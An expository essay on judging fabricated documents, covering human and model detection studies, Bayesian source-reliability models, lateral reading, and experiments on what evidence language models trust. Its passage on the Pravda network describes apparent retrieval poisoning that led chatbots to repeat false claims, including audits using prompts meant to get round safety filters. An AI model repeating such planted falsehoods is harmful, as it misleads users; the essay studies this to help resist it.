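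Content checks are likely to be weakest where retrieval is most useful, because people often use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about things the model did not learn in training. An average pass rate can hide this weakness. Suppose 95% of genuine documents pass a check, along with 10% of fabrications on familiar topics and 90% on new ones. In a test with equal numbers of fabrications on familiar and new topics, half of the fabrications will pass, which suggests a likelihood ratio of 1.9. For a user who asks about a new drug, the ratio is only 1.06.

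### Can people tell?

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, compared misinformation written by people with misinformation that models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 had paraphrased, rewritten or composed. They found that the generated versions could be harder for both people and detection software to detect, even when the meaning was the same. This suggests that readers and detectors relied partly on style, which a model can easily change while keeping the false claim.

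Much of the later research on human readers tests whether they can tell that a machine wrote a text. This is separate from whether the text is true, since a machine can paraphrase an accurate story. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) measured the two separately. Participants read news fragments and rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how likely each was to be human-written and how likely it was to be legitimate. The machine-written fragments came from six models, the strongest being GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Across 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people, ratings of human authorship were almost the same for human and machine text (p = 0.38, effect size 0.04). Fragments from small 7-billion-parameter models were rated no less likely to be human-written than those from GPT-4o.

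This is good evidence that readers could not pick out machine text by its style, but about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison rests on very few human ones. The paper included both true and false fragments but does not report error rates for true versus false ones, so it does not show how often readers accepted a fabrication.

The paper also contains an inconsistency that a content check can catch. Loth and colleagues write that each participant judged between 5 and 87 fragments, but 1,054 people who judged at least five each would have made more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318. The range may describe only some of the participants. A reader can see that the numbers conflict but can't tell from the paper which is wrong.

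The same three researchers report in *Industrialized Deception* (2026) that more suspicious people were not more accurate. If suspicion lowers a reader's acceptance rate from 95% to 57% for true documents and from 90% to 54% for fabrications, the likelihood ratio stays at 1.06. She believes fewer falsehoods, but a document she accepts is no more likely to be true. The researchers also found that tiredness made readers worse at detecting fakes, by 10.2 percentage points under sustained exposure.

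It is less clear whether experience helps. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged authenticity somewhat more accurately (correlation of 0.29), while *Industrialized Deception* calls the link negligible. Training seems to help only a little. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which untrained readers identified text from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, no better than chance. After training, they were right 55% of the time.

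### Can models tell?

Kanaan and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence about models. For an experiment, they had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write 980 false notices that asked the reader to do something. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each was credible and worth sharing. It accepted between 77% and 88% of the notices on logistics topics, such as a changed schedule or location, but only one of the 800 notices about consumer finance and disaster relief.

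The difference fits the argument about flaws. False requests for payments or login details resemble well-known scams, so a model can recognise the pattern. A false notice that a meeting has moved to another building contains nothing odd. But the judge was a fairly small model from 2024, and it was also deciding what was worth sharing, which is different from what is true. The acceptance rates cover only the notices written for the false set, so they can't give a likelihood ratio, which also requires a rate for genuine notices.

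In the same work, three models rated the credibility of 250 generated narratives and 250 genuine items on a seven-point scale, and the genuine items scored only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher. The gap was much larger, 2.09 to 2.43 points, in a separate comparison between 466 credible news items and 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false. The generated narratives got high ratings at least partly because most of them were true. Two annotators examined 150 of them and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading, and none as verifiably false. Kanaan and colleagues warn against reading the small gap as a failure to detect falsehoods.

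The larger gap shows that models can separate many false claims from credible news. But fact-checkers can label a claim false only if they find evidence against it, so an archive of their work leaves out the fabrications that nobody caught. Models that do well on such an archive may do much worse on false claims that nobody has been able to refute.

Specialised detectors have a similar weakness. *D-SECURE* (2026), a paper on combining evidence to detect misinformation, describes earlier work on detectors such as RoBERTa, a language model often trained to classify text. These detectors caught human-written and simple generated misinformation but struggled with more complex text that interleaved different content. When a false sentence sits among true ones, most of the text a detector processes is accurate.

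### The Pravda network

The best-known real-world case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish material from other sources, such as Russian state media. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, it had 182 domains and subdomains aimed at at least 74 countries and regions. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anybody reads them, which led several organisations to suspect that they are meant for search engines and chatbots.

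*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a test of whether chatbots repeat the network's claims, run by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to the full report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about each of 15 false claims in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it, and 18.22% gave no answer. Responses that repeated the claim but urged caution counted as misinformation.

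One prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which refers to Donald Trump's social media platform. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and one cited three articles from the network. There was no ban, because the app had never been available in Ukraine. But governments do block social media platforms, so the story is possible, and its text may contain no sign that it is false. The company and Ukrainian officials supplied the information that refuted it. The three articles were also not independent reports, because they came from the same network.

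Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, with four separate runs of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, though the rate for Gemini was 13.5%. The network's sites appeared in 34 responses (8%), almost all from Copilot, but only four of these used the links to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

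Several differences in method could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and two of its three prompt styles pushed them towards the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get round safety filters, for not publishing all its prompts, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged. NewsGuard put debunked claims in a separate category, so the last criticism applies mainly to responses that repeated a claim with a caveat.

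The two audits differ much less on how often chatbots linked to the network. The rate was 12% (56 of 450 responses) in NewsGuard's test and 8% in the later one. About 151 of NewsGuard's responses repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without linking directly to a Pravda story. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, and others may have found the same claim elsewhere. The 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, whether or not they got them from the network.

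Other audits found few links to the Pravda network. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. He asked about broad subjects such as peace talks and refugees, in five languages. Of 300 responses, 18% cited sources that he attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Neutral questions produced Russian state sources 11% of the time, compared with 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. In a 2026 investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named the network as a source for 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

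The researchers chose questions on subjects where Russian propaganda was likely to turn up, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. The problem also extends beyond this network. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news in general, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

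### Manipulation or a lack of other pages?

NewsGuard described the network's activity as "LLM grooming", a deliberate attempt to influence what models learn or retrieve. Alyukov and colleagues argue instead that chatbots cite the network when there is a data void, meaning that reliable sources have published little or nothing on the topic, so the search returns whatever is left.

Their main evidence is that all 34 citations of the network came from the ten prompts about narrow claims, five of which were taken from NewsGuard. The other three prompts, about well-known false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, produced none. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in response to all kinds of prompt. The broad questions in the study by Maristany de las Casas also produced hardly any links to the network, which fits their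 explanation.

The evidence for data voids is fairly good, although it comes from only 13 prompts, and repeating them adds no new topics. It does not rule out manipulation, because someone could deliberately publish false stories on topics that few other pages cover. Alyukov and colleagues concede this but think it unlikely here, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, so the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest.

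Under both explanations, a false page can succeed because the chatbot has little to compare it with. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gave ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's prompts, including the one about Truth Social. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. This may be because reliable pages on the subject were available by then, but the chatbots had probably changed too, and two prompts are not enough to identify the cause.

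The audits recorded only answers and citations, so they can't show whether a chatbot examined an article and found nothing wrong or never examined it.

### Will stronger models solve the problem?

More capable models should be better at spotting fabrications, because they know more, make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and can notice details that a hurried human would miss. A strong model might recall that the hospital named on the Velmorin page has no heart unit, or work out that the hospital could not have recruited 1,000 patients in the time stated. If the author published invented patient records, the model might notice that the numbers are too regular. It could also search for a trial registration.

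All of these improvements depend on a flaw in the text or a conflict with evidence the model can access. Suppose 120 of the 200 fabrications in the earlier example have such a flaw or conflict and 80 have neither. A weak checker that finds 20 of the 120 lets 180 fabrications through, as in the last row of the table. A perfect checker would find all 120 and reject no true documents, which would raise the probability that a passing document is true from 0.81 to 0.91. Raising it further would require new evidence about the remaining 80.

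Stronger models also help fabricators avoid mistakes. If only 40 of the 200 fabrications had a flaw, even the perfect checker could reach only 0.83. Whether better models help readers more than fabricators therefore depends on how much evidence is available outside the text. There may be plenty for a claim about a public event, but none for a private conversation or a measurement that only one laboratory made. Finding a flaw is also useful only if the model acts on it, which it may not do.

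A more capable model could still help with a flawless fabrication by recognising how little the check has shown. It could tell the user that it found no obvious errors on the Velmorin page, but also no evidence that the trial took place. This would prevent some false beliefs, but the model would have to give the same warning about an accurate page on a real trial that nobody else had reported yet.

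## How should plausibility and source reliability be combined?

A reader who has checked both a page's content and its source still has to combine the results. She may think a drug is very unlikely to cut hospital admissions by 95%, yet trust the journal that published the figure. If she can put rough numbers on both judgements, she can use probability theory to work out how much to believe the claim and how much to keep trusting the journal.

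### A model of a partly reliable source

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, set out a simple model of a source that may or may not be reliable. They wrote it for scientific instruments, but it can also represent witnesses and documents. It uses three probabilities:

- h is the probability that the claim is true, before the reader sees the report.
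- r is the probability that the source is reliable. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and does not assert it if it is false.
- a is the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim. It is the same whether the claim is true or false, so an unreliable source is no better than a coin toss.

The reader's view of the content sets h, and her view of the provenance mostly sets r. In the model, the truth of the claim has no effect on whether the source is reliable. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend this assumption with the example of an acquaintance who says that vaccines cause autism. Whether vaccines cause autism has no bearing on what kind of source the acquaintance is.

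After the report, the probability of the claim is

h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r)).

The top line covers the two ways in which a true claim can appear: a reliable source reports it, or an unreliable source happens to assert it. The bottom line adds the false claims that unreliable sources assert. The report is also evidence about the source, whose probability of being reliable becomes

hr / (hr + a(1 − r)).

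The table applies both formulas to claims about Velmorin, the invented heart drug, with a set at 0.5.

| Claim about hospital admissions | h | r | Claim after the report | Reliability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velmorin cuts them by at least 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Velmorin cuts them by 95% | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Velmorin cuts them by 95%, from a more trusted source | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

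The second row is easier to understand as counts for 10,000 claims, each as unlikely as this one and each with its own source. Of the 100 true claims, 80 have a reliable source that asserts them, and unreliable sources assert another 10. Of the 9,900 false claims, 1,980 have an unreliable source, and half of these sources (990) assert them. The reader therefore sees 1,080 assertions, of which 90 are true and 80 come from reliable sources.

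In the first two rows, the report has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is enough to make an evenly likely claim probable but not to make a very surprising one believable. In the third row, the ratio is 199 because so few sources are unreliable. A reader will believe a surprising truth on one source's word only if she already trusted that source highly, and even then the report lowers her trust in it.

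Later evidence can restore trust in a source. If a second, independent source with r = 0.8 makes the same 95% claim, the claim's probability rises from 0.08 to 0.45 and the first source's reliability recovers from 0.07 to 0.40. This agrees with the earlier result about witnesses, since each source has some credibility of its own. Olsson (2018) likewise notes in *Bayesian Epistemology* that greater coherence can make the sources more likely to be reliable, even where it does not make their claims more probable.

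The reader must not use the lower reliability to judge the same report again, because that would be the double counting Elizabeth Fricker warned against. If she put the new reliability of 0.07 back into the first formula, the claim's probability would fall from 0.08 to about 0.01, as if nobody had reported it. Merdes and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when one source makes several reports on the same claim. If the reader revises her trust after each report and uses the result to judge the next, her final belief can depend on the order in which the reports arrive. To avoid this, she has to return to her original values and consider all the reports together.

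### What would an unreliable source have claimed?

A report raises the source's reliability if h is greater than a, and lowers it if h is smaller. Setting a to 0.5 makes sense for a yes-or-no question, but an author who invents a figure has many to choose from. If only 1% of unreliable authors would have picked 95%, a is 0.01. With h = 0.01 and r = 0.8, the claim's probability then rises to 0.80, rather than the 0.08 it reaches when a is 0.5, and the source's reliability stays at 0.80. If the author sells Velmorin and would very probably exaggerate, a might be 0.9, and the claim's probability reaches only 0.05. So the author's interests matter as well as her general record, because they affect what she would claim if she were unreliable.

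The value of a also explains how fluent fabrications can win trust. Suppose a new website has an even chance of being reliable and publishes ten unrelated claims, each with a prior probability of 0.8. If a is 0.5, the probability that the site is reliable rises to 0.99, although nobody has confirmed any of the claims. But an author who wants to seem trustworthy will choose plausible claims. If that makes a 0.8, the probability stays at 0.5. A reader who assumes that unreliable authors write at random will trust such a site far too much.

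### Limits of the model

A source often reports evidence for a claim rather than the claim itself. The Velmorin page reports a trial, and even a real trial can mislead. Bovens and Hartmann's full equation accounts for this possibility, and it reduces to the formula above if the evidence always matches the truth. In their numerical example, the evidence has a probability of 0.75 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false, and h, r and a are all 0.5. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.625. If the source were certainly reliable, the probability would be 0.75, so even complete trust in the Velmorin page would support its claim only as strongly as the trial does.

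The model gives odd results when a source repeats itself. In the model, an unreliable source makes up each report afresh, so one that gives the same answer twice looks more reliable. If h = 0.1, r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, one report raises the claim's probability to 0.28. A matching report from a second, independent source raises it to 0.58, but a repeat from the first source raises it to 0.74. This may be right for a faulty thermometer whose readings jump about, but it is wrong for a web page, since an author who invents a figure can easily repeat it. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as random. He finds that varied evidence regains its usual advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased, at least when the sources are either fully independent or fully dependent.

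The basic model doesn't include liars either. They can be added, and testimony from a source that lies often enough then counts as evidence against the claim, as it did with the witnesses who accused Smith.

Detecting a lying source is much harder. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who received ten reports on one claim from the same source. Two readers revised their trust after every report, one using a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model and the other using a model by Olsson that allows for sources that are usually wrong. A third kept the same moderate trust throughout. When the readers knew nothing about the claim in advance, all three were about equally accurate, and none coped with a source that consistently reported the opposite of the truth.

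The two readers who revised their trust did no better because they could test the source only against their own uncertain beliefs. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can measure because they eventually find out who was pregnant. To choose a good value for r, a reader needs similar information, such as a publisher's track record.

### How people combine message and source

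In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether the source affects how people judge a message and whether the message affects how they judge the source. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing some claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, learned who had made them, and rated them again. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from a clinical nurse specialist in some versions and a drug addict in others. Ratings rose by 1.84 points on average when the speaker was reliable and fell by 0.72 when the speaker was unreliable.

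Another 131 people rated the speaker's reliability before and after learning what he had claimed. Expected claims, such as advice to drink plenty of fluids for a cough, raised his reliability rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments with 79 people each and found the same pattern, except that unexpected claims lowered the rating by only 0.2 points, too small a change to tell whether there was any effect.

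The 416 participants in a final experiment saw no mention of reliability. Some read an expected or an unexpected claim and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same speaker. They rated the second claim 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. People therefore seem to draw conclusions about a source from its content without being asked to. Neither group differed clearly from participants who saw only the second claim, so it is uncertain whether expected claims raised trust or unexpected ones lowered it.

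These results broadly fit Bovens and Hartmann's model, except that unreliable speakers made people believe claims less than before, whereas the worst possible source in the model has no effect. Collins and colleagues conclude that people sometimes treat a source's word as evidence of the opposite, as Olsson's model allows. But participants first saw the claim without a speaker, so a simpler possibility is that they assumed somebody sensible had made it. Learning that the speaker was a drug addict would then remove the support this assumption gave the claim.

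People also seem to multiply the effects of argument and source instead of adding them. Collins and colleagues describe an experiment by Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) in which a recommendation for a fictional energy drink contained either facts and figures or anonymous opinions, and came from either a circular email or an independent consumer watchdog. Good arguments from the reliable source were more convincing than the sum of the two separate effects would predict. This makes sense, because figures are weak evidence if the source may have invented them.

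### What is true, or whom to believe?

People do not always consider both. The Content-Source Integration model, published by the psychologists Stadtler and Bromme in 2014, describes how readers deal with conflicting documents. According to Londra and Saux, in *The effect of document source trustworthiness on the evaluation and strategic use*, readers in this model can resolve the conflict by asking what is true or by asking whom to believe. These two approaches match the two kinds of vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe. An experienced physician can use her own knowledge to judge which of two accounts of a treatment is true. A patient usually lacks that knowledge but can ask whom to believe instead. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, the physician has a well-informed value for h, while the patient has to rely mainly on r.

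Differences between sources influence readers who notice them. In *Readers' Processing and Use of Source Information* (2019), readers of conflicting scientific claims agreed more strongly with the more trustworthy source than a control group did. But Londra and Saux, who review earlier studies, conclude that non-experts rarely use sources to evaluate texts, even on unfamiliar topics.

Their own experiments suggest that this can change. Psychology students read two texts about treatments for cystic fibrosis and wrote an essay on which treatment was better. One text came from the proceedings of a scientific meeting and the other from the magazine of a pseudoscientific society. In a separate test, students had rated these publications 6.84 and 1.81 out of 10 for trustworthiness. Participants were instructed to notice where the information came from, yet in the first experiment the publication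 had no clear effect on which treatment they preferred. That experiment had only 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the second, participants had some training in evaluating sources beforehand, and they favoured the treatment from the scientific meeting.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar page quickly and open new browser tabs to see what others say about its publisher. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) named this practice in *Lateral Reading* and compared it with "vertical" reading, in which people stay on the page and study its text and design. They observed 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students, who thought aloud while evaluating live websites.

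In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants scored 2 for a specific and correct description of an organisation, 1 for a vague one and 0 for a wrong one.

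Another task concerned minimumwage.com, a website that argues against raising the minimum wage. It describes itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. Participants scored up to 4 points for tracing the site to the firm. After five minutes, anyone who had not reached the institute's website got a hint and three more minutes. The scores in the table are from before the hint, but the last two rows include the extra time.

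| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College page, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Academy page, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage page, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Identified the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time for those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

All the fact-checkers thought the Academy more reliable than the College, while 60% of the students chose the College. The students liked the College's logo, headings and lack of advertisements. Seven historians commented on its references, and several took them as a sign of quality. A publisher controls all of these. The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. One looked up the organisation after eight seconds and understood the article better when he returned. He recognised that its advice to schools not to single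 out any group was an argument against programmes to protect gay students.

The differences are large, but the sample was small and the fact-checkers were professionals. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites whose appearance hid something important, so the study shows where lateral reading helps most but doesn't measure how much it helps on an average page. The scores measure whether participants understood who was behind a page, not whether its claims were true.

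Students can learn some of the technique of lateral reading. Edutopia describes a classroom trial in which students who had six 50-minute lessons improved their scores on a credibility test by 71%, compared with 25% for students in ordinary government classes.

Lateral reading improves the reader's estimate of r. Suppose the Velmorin claim has a prior probability of 0.1, a is 0.5, and the reader gives an unknown publisher an even chance of being reliable (r = 0.5). The page then raises the claim's probability to 0.25. If she finds that the publisher is a front for the manufacturer and lowers r to 0.1, the probability is 0.12. If she finds it is a research hospital with an excellent record and raises r to 0.95, the probability is 0.81. She would also need to confirm that the hospital published the page.

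The other pages are testimony too, and they may be wrong or have copied one another. One fact-checker found a description of the institute on SourceWatch, a website about lobbying groups. She followed its citation to a radio story about a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign of an office for it. The radio story was stronger evidence than another page repeating SourceWatch's description would have been. Lateral reading finds little if nobody has written about the publisher.

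### Objections to relying on provenance

Good institutions make mistakes, which is a good reason never to set r at 1 and to look again when a respected source makes a surprising claim. Wineburg and McGrew describe a Virginia school textbook which claimed that thousands of African Americans fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. There is no evidence for this. The author had done her research on the internet, and one of her sources was the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Readers who looked only at the publisher's name would have missed this warning sign, so it is also worth checking a document's own sources.

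Unknown authors can be right, and the model treats them as uncertain rather than unreliable. If r and a are both 0.5, an unknown author's word raises the probability of an evenly balanced claim from 0.5 to 0.75, but that of a surprising claim only from 0.01 to 0.03. A reader who accepted all such surprising claims would accept 33 false ones for every true one. An unknown author can still offer evidence that doesn't depend on trust. Wineburg and McGrew cite research in which mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author because knowing who wrote it would not help them make sense of the text. Similarly, someone who ran a small trial can publish the data and invite others to repeat it. But a witness to a private conversation may have only her word, so a careful reader will sometimes disbelieve her when she is telling the truth.

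Trust can also follow social status. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who wrote about gullibility) calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury refuses to believe. Suppose a nurse reports that Velmorin has a certain side effect, a claim with a prior probability of 0.1, and her experience justifies setting r at 0.9. Her report should raise the probability to 0.68, but a reader who sets r at 0.3 because she is not a doctor will raise it only to 0.17.

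The reply is to judge sources by their competence, access to the facts and record, not by their standing. The nurse saw the patients, which is a better reason to believe her than a title would be. This answers much of the objection, but people who have long been ignored may have no published record to check. Content-based assessment doesn't avoid the problem either, because a reader who has never encountered a certain kind of mistreatment may find an accurate report of it implausible, and will then trust its source less.

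Finally, rejecting a claim because of its origin can be a fallacy. Critical thinking textbooks have traditionally listed attacks on a speaker and appeals to authority as fallacies, though Collins and colleagues note that scholars increasingly accept that such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Whether they are reasonable depends on how much the reader has to take on trust. Readers don't have to take anything on trust in a valid proof, but they have to trust the author a great deal when a figure is one that only the author could have measured.

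Even then, a bad source is usually a reason to ignore a report, not to believe the opposite. If r is 0, the formula gives h, the probability of the claim before the report. A reader who learns that lobbyists run minimumwage.com should return to her earlier view of minimum wages. She should believe the opposite of what the site claims only if she has evidence that it is wrong more often than right. Collins and colleagues warn that people who don't require such evidence can become polarised, because each political side will take the other's evidence as proof of the contrary.

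## What do models respond to when they judge content?

Researchers usually test what a model relies on in a document by changing one feature of the text and recording whether the model's answer changes.

### Relevance to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as "Are electric cars really green?", and used Google to find pages that argued for each answer. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", without web addresses or dates, and told it to answer only from these. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and measured its win rate as the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

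Wan and colleagues had another model edit the "yes" passages to see what raised the win rate. Some edits gave the passages features that make people trust a text, such as scientific references, extra information or a more neutral tone. Others made the passages more relevant to the question, for example by adding keywords or an opening statement that the text was about that question. As a control, some passages gained only the words "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

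The relevance edits raised the win rate substantially compared with the control, while the style changes lowered it or made no difference. The unedited passages showed much the same pattern. Passages closer in meaning to the question won more often in every model except GPT-4, and readability made no difference in any of the five.

The opening line is the clearest sign of a fault. Announcing that the Velmorin page is about whether the drug keeps patients out of hospital would give a reader no new reason to believe the 40% figure. Some of the other relevance edits did more than announce the topic. One added a sentence stating the passage's answer outright, which may simply have helped a weak model identify which side the passage was on.

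Ignoring scientific references is easier to defend, because the models had no way to look them up.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to the win rates, so a model's stated assessment of a document is a poor predictor of how much the model will rely on it.

Later work suggests that style matters more than this experiment implied, but its effect is inconsistent. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, had a model write false passages in six styles, including an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a blog. The encyclopedia and scientific styles misled models most on questions about a single fact, while news reports and confident language misled them most on questions that required combining two facts. Peng and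 colleagues rescaled the two-fact results to make the differences easier to see, so it is hard to tell how large they are.

Results from made-up passages may also be exaggerated. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compared artificial test passages with evidence that a search had returned for claims people wanted to verify. The artificial passages exaggerated features that are rare in real documents, which made models seem to rely on their documents more than they do. With the real evidence, no single feature of the text correlated much with how far models used it. Properties related to the source correlated more strongly, but this doesn't show what happens when a model is told the source.

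### Passages written by models

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), Tan and colleagues reported that models prefer model-written text, even when it is wrong. They paired each question with a Wikipedia passage and a model-written one of about the same length. They kept only the questions for which one passage led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one.

GPT-4 answered 91% of questions correctly on one set and 95% on another when the model-written passage was correct, but only 18% and 19% when the Wikipedia passage was correct. It had answered all of the latter questions correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 scored at most 22% when the Wikipedia passage was correct.

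Tan and colleagues summarised the preference in an index. They took the share of answers that followed the generated passage, subtracted the share that followed the Wikipedia passage, and divided the result by the sum of the two shares. On questions where only Wikipedia was right, a model that always followed the correct passage would score −1. The smaller Llama 2 model scored about 0.5, so it followed the false passage about three times as often as the true one.

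The preference was usually strongest for a model's own writing, but it extended to passages by other models and persisted when the generated passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. Tan and colleagues found two better explanations. Generated passages resembled the question more closely, and they were complete, whereas the search step had cut the Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words.

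*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a passage's author separately from that of its content. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 paraphrased human-written passages, changing the wording but keeping the facts. When the models then answered questions from an original and a paraphrase, neither showed much preference for its own writing. GPT-3.5 also chose a true human-written passage over a false one of its own about 70% of the time.

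The result changed when the models wrote new passages to fit a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 then named the new passage as its source 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on the other. LLaMA-2 showed no clear preference, at 38% and 57%. This test used only 100 passages and recorded which passage the models named, which may not be the one that influenced them.

The preference that Tan and colleagues found therefore seems to be mainly for text that fits the question, as in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. This still favours fabricators, who can write a page to answer exactly the question they expect people to ask. Honest writers usually write a page for some other purpose, and the answer may be far down it. But all of these tests used models that are now several generations old.

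### A sound method with impossible numbers

None of these experiments tested whether models check the numbers in a document. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested this on six newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. There seems to be no replication on later models yet.

In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and then gave its own best estimate. In one scenario, an investment team wanted to know what share of its customers a company keeps. In a typical version, an analyst said 75%, a senior colleague said 45%, a bank said 48% and one of the company's customers said 45%. The other scenarios were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

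Pradhan and Goley kept the analyst's estimate fixed and varied the support for it:

| Version of the message | What the analyst offers in support of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A mention of "my churn model" |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
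| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, plus an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable jargon | Technical terms that don't fit the task, with or without a statistic |

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is, and its width depends on the sample size. For 75% of 2,400 accounts, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 1.7 percentage points. The impossible version gives a margin of 0.03 points, which would require a sample of about 8 million. A reader can work this out from the message alone, just as a reader of the Velmorin page can compare the headline with the counts.

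The flaws in the other scenarios take more expertise to recognize. The advertising analyst ran an experiment in 14 regions, which can be divided into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. The appropriate test therefore can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the p-value in the message is 0.00003. In the disease scenario, the flaw is a correlation of 0.97 between measurements that are too noisy to agree so closely. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling at about 0.75 but also mention published values of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is probably better described as very implausible than as impossible.

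### How far do the answers move?

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with an index:

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

In the customer example, the other sources average 46%. The index is 0 if the model answers 46%, 1 if it answers 75%, and 0.5 if it answers 60.5%.

Over more than a million trials, the support for the claim made a large difference when nobody else agreed with the analyst. Adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the index by 0.45 on average, or about 13 percentage points in the customer example. This is reasonable, because a described method is better evidence than no method.

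But impossible statistics raised the index about 74% as much as valid ones did. For example, if the index was 0.40 for the method alone and 0.50 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.47 with impossible ones. A careful reader would give the analyst no extra credit for an impossible interval, and might well trust the analyst less, since it suggests carelessness or dishonesty.

Unsuitable jargon had little effect on the estimates, so technical language makes a model rely on a document only if the method sounds right for the task.

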